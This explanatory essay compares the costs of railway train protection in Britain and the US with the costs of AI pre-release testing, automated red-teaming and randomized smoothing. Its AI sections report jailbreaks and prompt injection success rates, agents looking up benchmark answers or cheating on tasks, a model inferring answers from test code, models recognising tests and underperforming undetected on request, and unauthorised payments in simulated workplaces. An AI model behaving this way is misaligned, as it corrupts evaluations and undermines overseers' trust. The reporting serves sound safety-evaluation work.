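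Evans thinks this margin has lost its purpose. In 1949 compensation was the only money value attached to a life, and the miner's widow received £984, or about £27,000 at 2009 prices. By 2009 the official value of preventing a death was £1.59 million, about 60 times as much. The rail regulator believed Parliament would have chosen other words in 1974 if it had wanted a different test. ATP would have cost more than eight times its benefits, and the Health and Safety Commission, which advised the government, concluded that fitting it everywhere was not reasonably practicable.

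The Transport Secretary, Brian Mawhinney, accepted this advice on 30 March 1995. According to Hansard (1995), he also accepted that ATP might be worth its cost on parts of the network and that it should be standard on new high-speed lines. The opposition wanted more, and in a debate that July, also in Hansard (1995), the Labour politician Michael Meacher pointed out that the busiest 30% of the network carried 80% of passenger miles. If costs had followed track length and benefits had followed passenger miles, fitting ATP only on that 30% would have cost about £5 million per life saved, much less than the full scheme but still more than six times the official value.

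Cost was very probably the real reason for the decision, since British Rail made its estimate beforehand, the pilots had worked, and the government still wanted ATP where it could be part of a new line. But Riddington, Beck and Cowie (2004), in *Evaluating train protection systems*, report that British Rail's board had blamed delays on tight finances and uncertainty about the future, while the government was preparing to privatise the railway. The company might therefore have been slow to install ATP even if its estimate had been more favourable.

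### A cheaper substitute

The railways then developed the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which checks a train only at certain points. Equipment on the track before a red signal triggers the brakes of any train that passes over it too fast. The system also brakes a train that passes the red signal. Railtrack, the company that took over the tracks at privatisation, planned to install it at 12,000 critical signals and dangerous speed restrictions.

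Railtrack expected TPWS to prevent about 65% of the accidents caused by passing red signals, for about 20% of the cost of ATP. If ATP cost £14 million per life saved, TPWS would cost about £4 million per life saved. On the same figures, replacing TPWS with ATP later would cost about £40 million per additional life saved, because the railway would pay the full price of ATP to prevent only the remaining 35% of accidents.

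TPWS may not stop a train travelling faster than about 75 mph within the stretch of track that signallers keep clear beyond each red signal. Railway Gazette reports that Sir David Davies, an engineer who reviewed train protection for the government, proposed a second speed trap at important signals on faster lines. This would make TPWS effective up to 100 mph and increase Railtrack's capital cost from £193 million to £263 million. Fitting the trains would cost another £50 million.

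TPWS was worse value than Railtrack had expected. Evans put its cost over 20 years at £550 million and its benefits at £99 million, or about £11 million per life saved. The comparison with ATP is rough, because Evans did not discount the figures for TPWS and used 2002 prices. But TPWS, too, cost several times more than the official values could justify. In 1999 Parliament approved regulations that made TPWS compulsory, so nobody had to show that it was reasonably practicable.

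### Southall and Ladbroke Grove

In September 1997 a Great Western express passed a red signal at Southall, west of London, and hit a freight train, killing seven people. The express carried ATP from the pilot scheme, but it was switched off. In October 1999 a local train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, on the same line, and collided with another express, killing 31 people. The local train belonged to Thames Trains, which had not installed ATP. Consultants had told the company a year earlier that ATP was not worth the cost.

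ATP would presumably have prevented the Ladbroke Grove crash. TPWS would probably have prevented it too, but not the Southall crash, according to the London Review of Books' *Delays that kill*. The government put forward the TPWS regulations two months before Ladbroke Grove, so that crash did not prompt them. At Southall the railway had already paid for ATP, so the purchase price cannot explain why it was off. After Ladbroke Grove, the pilot lines used their ATP almost all the time.

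A joint inquiry into train protection called in 2001 for full ATP by 2008 on every route with trains faster than 100 mph. The industry replied that such a fast programme would cost £75 million per life saved, because TPWS would already be preventing most of the accidents by then. It also argued that more people would die as passengers moved to the roads, which are less safe than trains. The government accepted the industry's case. Evans and a colleague later studied a similar safety measure paid for through higher fares, and found that the shift to cars would change total casualties only slightly.

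### Whether averages undervalue disasters

The worst accident in British Rail's records that ATP could have prevented killed seven people, at Paisley in 1979. British Rail's report said it was "all too easy" to imagine one with ten times as many deaths, but acknowledged that it had found no way to include such an accident in its calculations, and that this was a weakness.

Riddington and colleagues tried to include it by simulating the line from Paddington, in London, to Didcot, where both crashes happened. For each year, the simulation drew a random number of accidents and a random severity for each, based on past records. It did this for 1,000 imaginary futures. In the case the researchers thought most likely, ATP was worth its cost in 48% of the futures. The median result was a loss of £0.6 million, but the average was a gain of £10.8 million because a few futures contained a disaster.

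This result depends more on the assumptions than on the simulation. With an 8% discount rate and each life valued at £1 million, ATP paid off in only 10% of the simulated futures and lost £6.4 million on average. The more favourable case assumed a 3% rate, £2.5 million per life and about a third more red signals passed each year. An ordinary average also accounts for disasters if the analyst knows how likely they are. A 1% chance of 100 deaths adds one expected death, the same as one certain death.

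A more serious difficulty is that a few decades of records may not contain a disaster. In the severity figures that Riddington and colleagues used, the worst three of 480 accidents account for nearly 30% of the expected casualties. Leaving out such accidents would make the estimate much too low. But even if British Rail made this mistake, correcting it would raise the benefits of network-wide ATP only from about 12% to 14% of the cost.

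Some people would give extra weight to large accidents even with perfect data. Riddington and colleagues cite research in which people particularly wanted to avoid disasters and risks that passengers cannot control. But three large British studies that Evans reviews found no case for valuing a death more highly because many others die in the same accident. One of them, covering opinion after Ladbroke Grove, found that people valued preventing rail and road deaths about equally. Hansard (2002) records that safety officials had stopped encouraging a higher value for rail accidents, partly because of such research.

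### The British record since 1995

In hindsight, the decision not to equip the whole network looks mostly right. If British Rail had installed ATP everywhere in time to prevent the Southall and Ladbroke Grove crashes, it would have saved 38 lives for £759 million, or about £20 million each. Counting the injured would lower this figure, but it would still be far above the official value of preventing a death. The decision looks worse for the line out of Paddington, where the pilot scheme had already equipped the track and Thames Trains would mainly have had to equip its trains.

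Evans found that between the installation of TPWS and early 2012, nobody died in an accident that ATP could have prevented. This cannot be attributed to TPWS alone, because the rate of fatal train accidents had been falling by about 5.5% a year since the 1960s. According to RSSB's *Annual Health and Safety Report 2024/25*, Britain had no fatal train accident of any kind between 2007 and 2020.

In October 2024 two trains collided head-on at Talerddig in Wales, and a passenger died. The line had the European Train Control System, a modern form of ATP, but the rails were slippery, and automatic braking cannot prevent wheels from sliding.

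A collision near Bedford on 19 June 2026 is stronger evidence against the decision. White reports in *Interim report released on Elstow train collision in Bedfordshire* that a passenger train passed a red signal at 58 mph and hit another that had stopped unexpectedly, killing the driver and injuring over 160 passengers. TPWS becomes unreliable at 75 mph, well above the train's speed, so speed alone does not explain why the train did not stop. Hutchinson (2026), in *Bedford train crash report highlights technical faults and missed warnings*, describes a sequence of missed warnings and unrecognised alarms, and the investigation continues. A working ATP system would probably have prevented this crash, but one death in more than 20 years of TPWS would not change the cost-benefit calculation much.

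### Positive train control in the United States

American railways had automatic braking systems on many lines from the 1920s, but regulators let them remove much of the equipment after the Second World War, when they were short of money. From 1970, US accident investigators repeatedly called for a modern replacement. The Federal Railroad Administration, which regulates railway safety, reported to Congress in 1994 and 2004 that the safety benefits were too small to justify making one compulsory.

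The modern system, positive train control (PTC), prevents collisions between trains and derailments caused by speeding, and stops trains from entering work zones or running through a switch left in the wrong position. In 2005 a freight train ran through such a switch at Graniteville, South Carolina, and released chlorine gas that killed nine people. On 12 September 2008 a commuter train apparently passed a red signal at Chatsworth in Los Angeles and hit a freight train head-on, killing 25. Congress gave final approval to a law requiring PTC less than three weeks later. Both houses had already passed versions of the bill before Chatsworth, so the crash probably did more to speed up the law than to cause it.

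The regulator then had to write the detailed rules and analyze their costs. Roskind (2009), in *Positive Train Control Systems*, estimated that PTC would cost $13.2 billion over 20 years and bring safety benefits of $674 million. The table uses Evans's summary of all three systems, with the cost per life calculated in the same way as for ATP.

| | British ATP | British TPWS | American PTC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
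| Cost over 20 years | £482 million | £550 million | $13.2 billion |
| Casualties prevented | £25 million | £59 million | $473 million |
| Damage and disruption prevented | £32 million | £40 million | $201 million |
| Benefits divided by cost | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |
| Cost per life saved | £14 million | £11 million | $165 million |
| Official value of preventing a death | £0.78 million | £1.25 million | $6 million |
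| Adopted | No | Yes | Yes |

Maintenance made up 64% of the expected cost of PTC, while central offices and development, largely a one-off cost, made up 2%. Even if the railways had received all the equipment free, maintaining it would have cost 12 times the value of the safety benefits.

Roskind also considered benefits to business. For example, if PTC helped trains run at more economical speeds, a 5% fuel saving would be worth over $400 million a year. Such gains might close the gap within 20 to 25 years, but they depended on further technology that nobody had yet shown to be practical. At first, PTC might even reduce the number of trains a line could carry.

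Congress had set a deadline of the end of 2015, which the railways missed. After extensions, the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announced on 29 December 2020 that PTC was working on all 57,536 miles of route that required it. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) cites an official estimate of about $14 billion for full installation. The industry's figures were similar, at $9–10 billion for the freight railways and over $3.5 billion for commuter lines. Roskind had expected installation to cost less than $5 billion and most of the $13.2 billion to go on later maintenance. The true ratio of benefits to costs is therefore probably even lower than 0.05, unless the gains to business were large.

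GAO, the audit office of Congress, found in 2024 that running and maintaining PTC took about 4% of a typical commuter railway's operating budget. Of the 17 railways that gave complete figures, 15 expected this cost to rise.

### The case for each choice

Supporters of compulsory train protection start from the traditional principle that a railway should prevent every accident it knows how to prevent. The principle appeals most where the victims are passengers who could not protect themselves. Many other countries seem to have followed it. In 2009 ATP covered 99% of the track in the Netherlands and 90% in Germany, but only 4% in the United Kingdom. An elected parliament may also decide that the official value of a life is too low for such accidents. The American regulator read the 2008 law this way, writing that Congress had "in effect set its own value on PTC".

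Ellig, an economist at George Mason University, objects that Congress made no such considered judgement, because its hearings and committee reports contained no analysis of costs, benefits or alternatives. Excluding trespassers, only about 3% of American railway deaths in the 2000s came from collisions and derailments, while almost nine in ten happened at level crossings, where PTC does not prevent collisions with cars.

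The strongest argument for the British decision is that the same money could save more people elsewhere. If other measures could save a life for $6 million, the official American value of a life, the money spent on PTC would have saved over 2,000 people instead of about 80. But this holds only if somebody spends the money on those measures. In Britain taxpayers probably bore most of the cost of TPWS, and a minister could have spent the same sum on roads or hospitals. American freight railways are private companies that paid for most of their own equipment. Without the law, they could have kept the money or paid it to shareholders instead of spending it on other safety measures, such as improving level crossings.

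## Red-teaming and evaluating AI models before release

AI companies release new models so often that they pay for much of their safety testing again every few weeks, whereas a railway can use the same train protection equipment for decades. In an evaluation, testers give a model a set of tasks and score the results. In red-teaming, people or programs try to make the model misbehave, for example by searching for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets it to provide help its makers trained it to refuse.

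### What a thorough test consists of

Companies publish many of the results in safety reports called system cards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers the flagship model the company released in September 2026. The model was the first that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, which roughly means it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

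Part of the cost is experts' time. To test whether models could troubleshoot failed biology experiments, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures they had used and three questions about errors in each. Twelve independent experts then answered the questions, because a model's score means little without a human score to compare it with. An expert at the 80th percentile scored 36%, and Astra scored 48%. OpenAI doesn't say how much this work cost. If each expert spent ten minutes on each of the 156 questions and earned $100 an hour, the human comparison alone cost about $31,000.

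OpenAI can compare later models with the same human scores, so it only has to collect them once for each test. But tests quickly become so easy that they no longer distinguish better models from worse ones. OpenAI has already retired two hacking tests for this reason, and it is considering retiring the biology test because it may soon be too easy as well.

Testers also have to build an environment for the model to work in. An agent, a model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks, needs realistic software to act on. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) report in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* that setting up a single benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) could take a person-week before they built shared software for the purpose. Hacking tests must also isolate the model from outside computers. OpenAI tightened its controls in 2026 after a security incident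 involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which difficult problems from a hacking test played a central part.

Computing is a large expense in evaluating AI agents. In PaperBench, an agent has to reproduce the results of 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), model fees are about $400 per paper, and grading by a second model adds $66 per paper. Including rented chips, one evaluation on all 20 papers costs about $9,500.

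One run of each task is often not enough, because an agent may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. On τ-bench, a test of customer service, an agent's score fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed on the same task eight times in a row. If its chance of success had been 60% on every task, the second score would have been 0.6⁸, or less than 2%. So the agent was much more reliable on some tasks than on others, and a single run cannot show which.

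Testing also takes time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, received access to OpenAI's next flagship model on 26 October 2026. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), SecureBio delivered preliminary findings four days later and a final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November, 22 days after SecureBio got access. OpenAI was still changing the model during that time, so the tests did not necessarily delay the release. But if a new model brings in an extra $1 million a day, a one-week delay costs $7 million, far more than any computing bill in the table below.

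### Measured prices

The prices come from Hugging Face. Most of these benchmarks measure ability rather than safety, but companies use similar ones to judge how dangerous a model could be. OpenAI, for example, uses a version of MLE-Bench to assess whether its models could speed up AI research.

| Test | What one evaluation covers | Cost |
|---|---|---:|
| HELM (2022) | One language model, 42 kinds of written task | $85–$10,926 |
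| SWE-bench Verified Mini | One agent repairing 50 software faults | $4–$1,600 |
| GAIA | One agent answering questions that need research | $8–$2,829 |
| MLE-Bench | One agent in 75 machine-learning competitions | about $5,500 |
| PaperBench | One agent reproducing 20 papers | about $9,500 |
| Holistic Agent Leaderboard | Nine models on nine benchmarks | about $40,000 |
| The same, with eight runs of everything | | about $320,000 |

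The Holistic Agent Leaderboard took 21,730 runs, at an average of $1.84 each. The cost of running a single benchmark can vary by a factor of several hundred, because some models are far more expensive than others and some agents use the model much more heavily. Spending more doesn't reliably produce a better result. On a test of web browsing, one combination of model and tools scored 40% for $1,577, while another scored 42% for $171.

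Rare failures are much more expensive to rule out. As in the example of the car that must not miss pedestrians, showing that a model fails at most once in *n* runs takes about 3*n* runs without a failure. At $1.84 per run, this would cost about $55,000 for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and about $5.5 million for 1 in a million. The results would apply only to tasks like those in the test, and an attacker looks for unusual ones.

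### Why agent tests are hard to shrink

Testers can make simple question-and-answer benchmarks much smaller by dropping questions that do little to distinguish between models. A question's usefulness for ranking models is roughly proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the fraction of models that answer it correctly. This is 0.25 when half the models answer correctly, but only about 0.01 when 99% do. Many questions also measure nearly the same thing, so testers can drop most of those too.

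Hugging Face describes research showing that HELM could rank models nearly the same way with 100 to 200 times less computing. The researchers used little computing to test every model, then used more only on the leading ones. HELM's original evaluation of 30 models cost roughly $100,000, so this reduction would have lowered the cost to between $500 and $1,000. Another team cut MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 14,000 questions to 100 with an error of about 2%.

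A similar method cuts the cost of evaluating agents by a factor of only 2 to 3.5, by keeping just the tasks on which 30% to 70% of earlier attempts succeeded. With that saving, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard would still cost between $11,000 and $20,000. Agent benchmarks often have only a few dozen tasks, and they are expensive because each run is long. Removing tasks also makes the results noisier. If an agent succeeds on half of 50 tasks, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, and with 15 tasks it would be about 25. Hugging Face found no general method that reduces the cost when the task is to train another model.

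Shortening a benchmark may make it useless as a safety test even if it still ranks models correctly. Questions that almost every model passes are removed first because they add little to the ranking. But if one of those questions tests whether a model will help with a weapon, safety testers need it to find the one model that fails.

### New versions and new tools

Testers can't assume that results for one version of a model will hold for the next, which limits their savings. One of SecureBio's tests asks an agent for help in getting dangerous DNA orders past the screening that DNA manufacturers use. With the outer safety filters switched off, earlier OpenAI models had refused every request, but the first variant of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1%. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused them all. The filters in the finished product blocked these requests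 throughout, but the model's own refusals matter when someone gets around the filters.

GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days apart. OpenAI released a series of smaller updates in between, and its *Deployment safety* page lists separate safety documents for many of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) covers an update to two cheaper models 15 days after their first safety results, and reports new tests for jailbreaks, health advice, factual errors and deception. A version specialised for biologists and chemists also needed its own tests of dangerous biological knowledge, hacking and AI research, described in OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026).

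The same model can behave differently when its instructions change. In OpenAI's simulated workplaces, GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, caused an unintended outcome such as an unauthorised payment in 18.8% of tasks. When its instructions explained when to ask for the user's approval, the rate fell to 8.0%. A company that builds a product on the model with different instructions and tools cannot rely on either figure. It also may not know when to test again, because some providers replace the model behind a service without notice, as Kapoor and colleagues found.

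Some of this work is duplicated. Hugging Face points out that a laboratory, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each pay to run nearly the same benchmark on the same model. If they published complete records of each run and not just a final score, others could reuse the results. Sharing records would help with capability tests of widely used models, but a company that uses a model with its own tools and instructions would still need to run its own tests.

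### Trials with human volunteers

The most expensive evaluations measure what people can do with a model's help. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial, run in summer 2025, of 153 people with little laboratory experience. The volunteers attempted tasks similar to those needed to produce a virus from its genetic material. One group could use language models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

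If each volunteer had worked for 100 hours at $25 an hour, wages alone would have come to about $380,000, before laboratory space, materials and supervisors. Yet the trial was too small to rule out a serious danger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from *p*₁ to *p*₂, researchers need about

people per group = 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

For a doubling from 5% to 10%, this gives about 430 people per group, more than five times as many as took part. On the same assumptions, their wages would exceed $2 million. The results appeared half a year after the trial, when companies had released newer models. Nobody could repeat such a trial for every version at the current pace of releases.

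Companies therefore rely on cheaper substitutes. In 2024, OpenAI had 100 biologists and students write answers about biological threats, with or without GPT-4, but they did no laboratory work. For GPT-6.2, it used 21 unpublished experimental results from seven academics to test whether the model could predict which hypotheses an experiment would support. In another test, the model carried out simulated laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the descriptions of both GPT-6.2 tests.

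These substitutes don't measure how much a model helps novices. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a written exam about laboratory problems, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% and human experts 21.6%. Leading models already outscored the experts on it in mid-2025, when the trial found no clear benefit for novices. A high score shows that the knowledge is in the model, but a novice may ask the wrong questions or lack the manual skill to use the answers. Newer models may well help novices more, but only another trial could measure by how much.

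Few testers outside the AI companies have the money for such trials. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had a budget of about £66 million a year in 2025. Its American counterpart received $10 million in 2024. If it spent nothing on staff, that would pay for about 30 evaluations the size of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, each with eight repeats. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI agents can do, received a $17 million grant the same year.

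### Days instead of months

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported, citing eight people familiar with OpenAI's tests, that the company had sharply cut its testing time (reproduced in Goldbach, 2025, *Need Longer AI Testing Time*). Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. The sources blamed competition and said the new tests were less thorough. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

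OpenAI replied that automated tests and other efficiencies had shortened the work, and that it still tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Both accounts may be correct. A program can run a fixed list of tests much faster than people can, but it might not find what the GPT-4 testers found after two months. The comparison with GPT-4 is also somewhat unfair, because OpenAI spent those six months improving the model's behaviour as well as testing it.

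The article described a second cutback, in fine-tuning, which is further training on specialised material. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune its models on subjects such as virology, to find out how capable a determined group could make them. This is expensive because it needs outside experts, special data, engineers and computing. OpenAI had done it only in a limited way, with an older and less capable model. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the safety report for o3-mini gave a result for a fine-tuned version of the older GPT-4o but none for newer models. OpenAI answered that there was no agreed method for such tests.

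A few days later, OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, its policy on testing for severe dangers. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, quote Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, who criticised it for no longer requiring tests of fine-tuned models. OpenAI also stopped testing before release whether its models could manipulate people on a large scale. It planned to rely on its terms of service and monitoring how people used the models, which replaced a cost for each version with a cost for each use. But cost may not have been the reason for the change, since a researcher outside OpenAI told Goldman and Kahn that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. If so, cheaper tests would not have helped much.

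In October 2024, Anthropic also relaxed its policy of reassessing a model after three months of accumulated improvements. It extended the interval to six months, saying that the shorter one led to rushed and poorer work. Running fewer but better tests can be sensible, though a lot can change in six months.

OpenAI has since restored part of what it cut. For GPT-6 Astra, both OpenAI and SecureBio tested a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the usual refusals. These tests show what someone could do with the model after removing its safeguards, but not what the model could learn from further training on virology data, which the original promise was meant to address.

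The time allowed for tests has grown from the few days reported for o3, but it is still far short of six months. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. OpenAI ran further evaluations, confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, and released the model two days later. The company does sometimes accept a delay. Later that month it withdrew the planned release of GPT-6.1 over security worries, according to Hale (2026) in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*.

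### Automated red-teaming

Much of the time OpenAI saves comes from having models attack each other. An attacker model writes a prompt to make the target model misbehave, and another model or a simple program checks the target's response to see whether the attack worked. The attacker then revises its prompt and tries again, thousands of times if necessary. Developers can train the attacker by rewarding it for successful attacks, and use those attacks to train the target to resist. OpenAI calls its trained attacker GPT-Red.

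One part of the testing of GPT-6 Astra was measured at about 200,000 hours on graphics chips equivalent to Nvidia's A100. At $1.50 to $2.50 an hour, the rates Hugging Face assumes for a weaker and a stronger chip, this would cost $300,000 to $500,000. That would pay an expert at $200 an hour for roughly a year. The figure covers only the computing for the target model, so the true cost was higher. Replaying known attacks against the next version is cheap, though, because nobody has to invent them again.

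The automated searches found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. Four private red-teaming firms, which combined human experts with their own programs, found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak. This doesn't prove that programs are better than people, because OpenAI's searches could read the model's private reasoning and the internal rules of its safeguards, while the firms had more limited access. OpenAI also doesn't say whether the jailbreaks from its own searches would have met the same criteria.

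Other results suggest that attacks collected from outside are still valuable. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that an agent will read. Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks in OpenAI's automated tests. If each attempt had an independent 0.21% chance of success, 15 attempts would succeed at least once about 3% of the time. The security firm Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks selected from its public red-teaming contests, and estimated a success rate over 15 attempts of 8.5% for Astra and 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model. OpenAI and Gray Swan tested different scenarios, so the gap between 3% and 8.5% is only a hint that OpenAI's attackers had missed some methods.

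Human red-teaming becomes more expensive as models improve. The UK AI Security Institute reported in late 2025 that its experts needed about ten minutes to find a general jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, and more than seven hours for another released six months later. Some of that time goes into attacking the separate filters that companies place around their models. A fixed payment to a red-teaming firm therefore buys less and less evidence, which makes automated searches more attractive.

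Programs are most useful where a computer can check whether an attack succeeded. In December 2026 the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, about its hardest simulated company network. Both models took over the network in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra did so at a median cost of $168, which excludes the cost of building the network. The safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Because both models succeeded every time, the institute can no longer use this test to tell which is the better hacker, and it will have to pay for a harder one to measure further progress.

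Automated scores can be badly wrong when nobody examines the individual runs. Kapoor and colleagues used a language model to read the records of their runs and found agents that had looked up a benchmark's answers online instead of solving its tasks. They also found that one set of tools had leaked test data to the agent, so they had to discard results they had already paid for. In one of OpenAI's biology tests, some unfinished versions of a model used the name of a variable in the test software to work out how many correct answers to expect.

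A model can also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI found that Astra sometimes reasons about how graders will judge it. When testers told it to underperform, it did so without being detected. Repeating the same test many times does not solve this problem. OpenAI partly avoids it by replaying more than 54,000 real tasks from its own engineers, because the model finds these harder to distinguish from ordinary work. But such tasks rarely contain the extreme situations that worry safety researchers most.

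### Which models still get human testers

OpenAI, whose cutbacks are the best documented, still uses human testers, but it has automated much of the routine work and reserves the most extensive outside testing for its most capable models. GPT-6 Astra was tested by the four red-teaming firms, SecureBio, Gray Swan and Irregular, a company that specialises in hacking. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without any safety report, saying it was not among the most advanced models.

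The tests were probably shortened partly to save money but mainly to save time. The people who spoke to the *Financial Times* blamed the rush to release, and none of OpenAI's published documents compares the price of longer testing with its benefits. The method worked, since patient testers found dangers in GPT-4 and SecureBio found a fault in GPT-6.2 Astra within days. If lost time is the main obstacle, lower fees for experts would not bring back six-month tests, but faster methods could make up for some of the loss.

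Reserving the best tests for the most capable models makes sense if danger depends mostly on ability, since a model that cannot find unknown software flaws needs less protection against people who would misuse them. But weaker models may behave worse. In December 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reported results from 25 automated scenarios in which agents could cheat on a task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Testing only the better of Google's two models would not have shown how often the other one cheats.

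## Safety checks that run on every query

Tests before release can miss a jailbreak that somebody invents later, so AI companies also run checks while people are using a model. If a check costs *F* to develop and *c* each time it runs, then over *N* queries

average cost per query = *F* / *N* + *c*.

Suppose a check costs $1 million to develop and a tenth of a cent to run. Over a million queries, it costs just over a dollar per query, nearly all of it for development. Over ten billion queries, the development cost falls to a hundredth of a cent per query, but each check still costs a tenth of a cent to run, so the total bill keeps growing with use. A company can reduce the running cost only by making the check cheaper to run or by running it on fewer queries.

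Anthropic has done both with the classifiers that screen conversations with Claude. Randomized smoothing, which provides a mathematical guarantee, has mostly been limited to research.

### Randomized smoothing

An attacker can often make a neural network mislabel a picture by changing it too slightly for a person to notice. Programs that check every possible change exactly cannot handle large networks. Randomized smoothing gives a statistical guarantee instead, and it works on a network of any size because it uses only the network's answers.

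The program makes many copies of the picture, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer. The noise is much larger than the attacker's change and drowns it out. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change smaller than a certain size, the certified radius, can alter the majority answer:

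*R* = (σ / 2) × (Φ⁻¹(*p*₁) − Φ⁻¹(*p*₂)).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, *p*₁ is the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common answer, and *p*₂ is the probability that it gets the second most common answer. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. In practice the program uses the worst case, *p*₂ = 1 − *p*₁, which simplifies the formula to *R* = σ × Φ⁻¹(*p*₁).

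If σ is 0.5 and 99% of noisy copies get the same answer, the radius is about 1.16. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel. A change of size 1 could alter 100 pixels by a tenth of the full brightness range each.

Nobody can calculate *p*₁ exactly for a neural network, so the program estimates it from repeated runs. Even if all *n* runs give the same answer, *p*₁ may be slightly below 1. With 99.9% confidence, it is at least 0.001^(1/*n*), and this bound limits the radius the program can certify.

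| Runs, all with the same answer | Lower limit for *p*₁ | Largest certified radius |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 0.933 | 1.5σ |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 2.5σ |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 3.2σ |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 3.8σ |

Each tenfold increase in runs adds less than the one before. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 runs per certificate. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, this took 110 seconds per picture on one graphics card. At that speed, certifying one second of 30-frame-per-second video from a car's camera would take 55 minutes.

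Most of this computation provides assurance rather than protection. Cohen and colleagues used 100 runs, which took 0.15 seconds, to get the majority answer without a certificate. A company could therefore get much of the protection with a hundred times the computation of an ordinary answer, but it would not know how large a change each answer could withstand.

Smoothing also makes the classifier less accurate, because it has to recognise objects through noise. With the weakest noise, it classified 67% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly, while an ordinary network of the same design classifies about 76% correctly. It was both correct and certified against changes of size 0.5 for 49% of pictures. Certifying against larger changes requires stronger noise. At size 3, it was both correct and certified for 12% of pictures, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures fell to 44%.

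The guarantee also covers only small changes to pixel values. It doesn't cover shifting or rotating a picture, which changes many pixels by a lot even though a person would hardly notice. A certificate shows that the answer is stable, but a stable answer can still be wrong. The certificate itself has a 0.1% chance of being wrong. An attacker who cannot change the answer may still be able to make the vote so close that the program gives no answer.

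### Attempts to make smoothing cheaper

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) moves most of the computation for each query to a preparation stage. It trains a second network to predict the outcome of the vote, using votes already run on the training pictures. One run of this network then replaces 10,000 runs of the original. The share of pictures that were both correctly classified and certified fell by less than one percentage point. The computation saved made up for the preparation after 50,000 to 100,000 queries, or about 200,000 when compared with methods that already save runs on easy pictures.

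The company has to repeat the preparation whenever it changes the classifier or the strength of the noise. The main experiments also allowed a 25% chance of an invalid certificate, for both the new method and the full vote, whereas Cohen and colleagues had allowed 0.1%. Park and colleagues tested stricter levels separately. A 10,000-fold saving is impressive, but a certificate with 75% confidence is of little use for a safety-critical system.

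Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, deliberately weakened the guarantee. Their check may wrongly approve at most 5% of inputs on average. It needs 51 runs per picture, 50 for the answer and one for the certificate, instead of 2,000. It certified 56% of ImageNet pictures against very small changes, compared with 70% for the full method. The error rate can be higher than 5% for particular kinds of picture, which an attacker could look for.

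The same check can also be the first stage of a cascade, where only the pictures it rejects go through the full procedure. The cascade certified 72% of the pictures, but it reduced the average number of runs only by a factor of 2.4, to 829, because about 40% of the pictures went on to the full procedure.

Language models add a different problem because their input consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and you can't add a little random noise to a word as you can to the brightness of a pixel. The original mathematics therefore does not carry over directly, as *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains. SmoothLLM, an early method for text, changes random characters in several copies of a prompt and combines the model's responses. Its guarantee assumes that a jailbreak always fails once a certain number of characters have changed.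 *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this is rarely true, because the jailbreak's success rate falls gradually instead of dropping to zero, and it derives a weaker guarantee from measured success rates.

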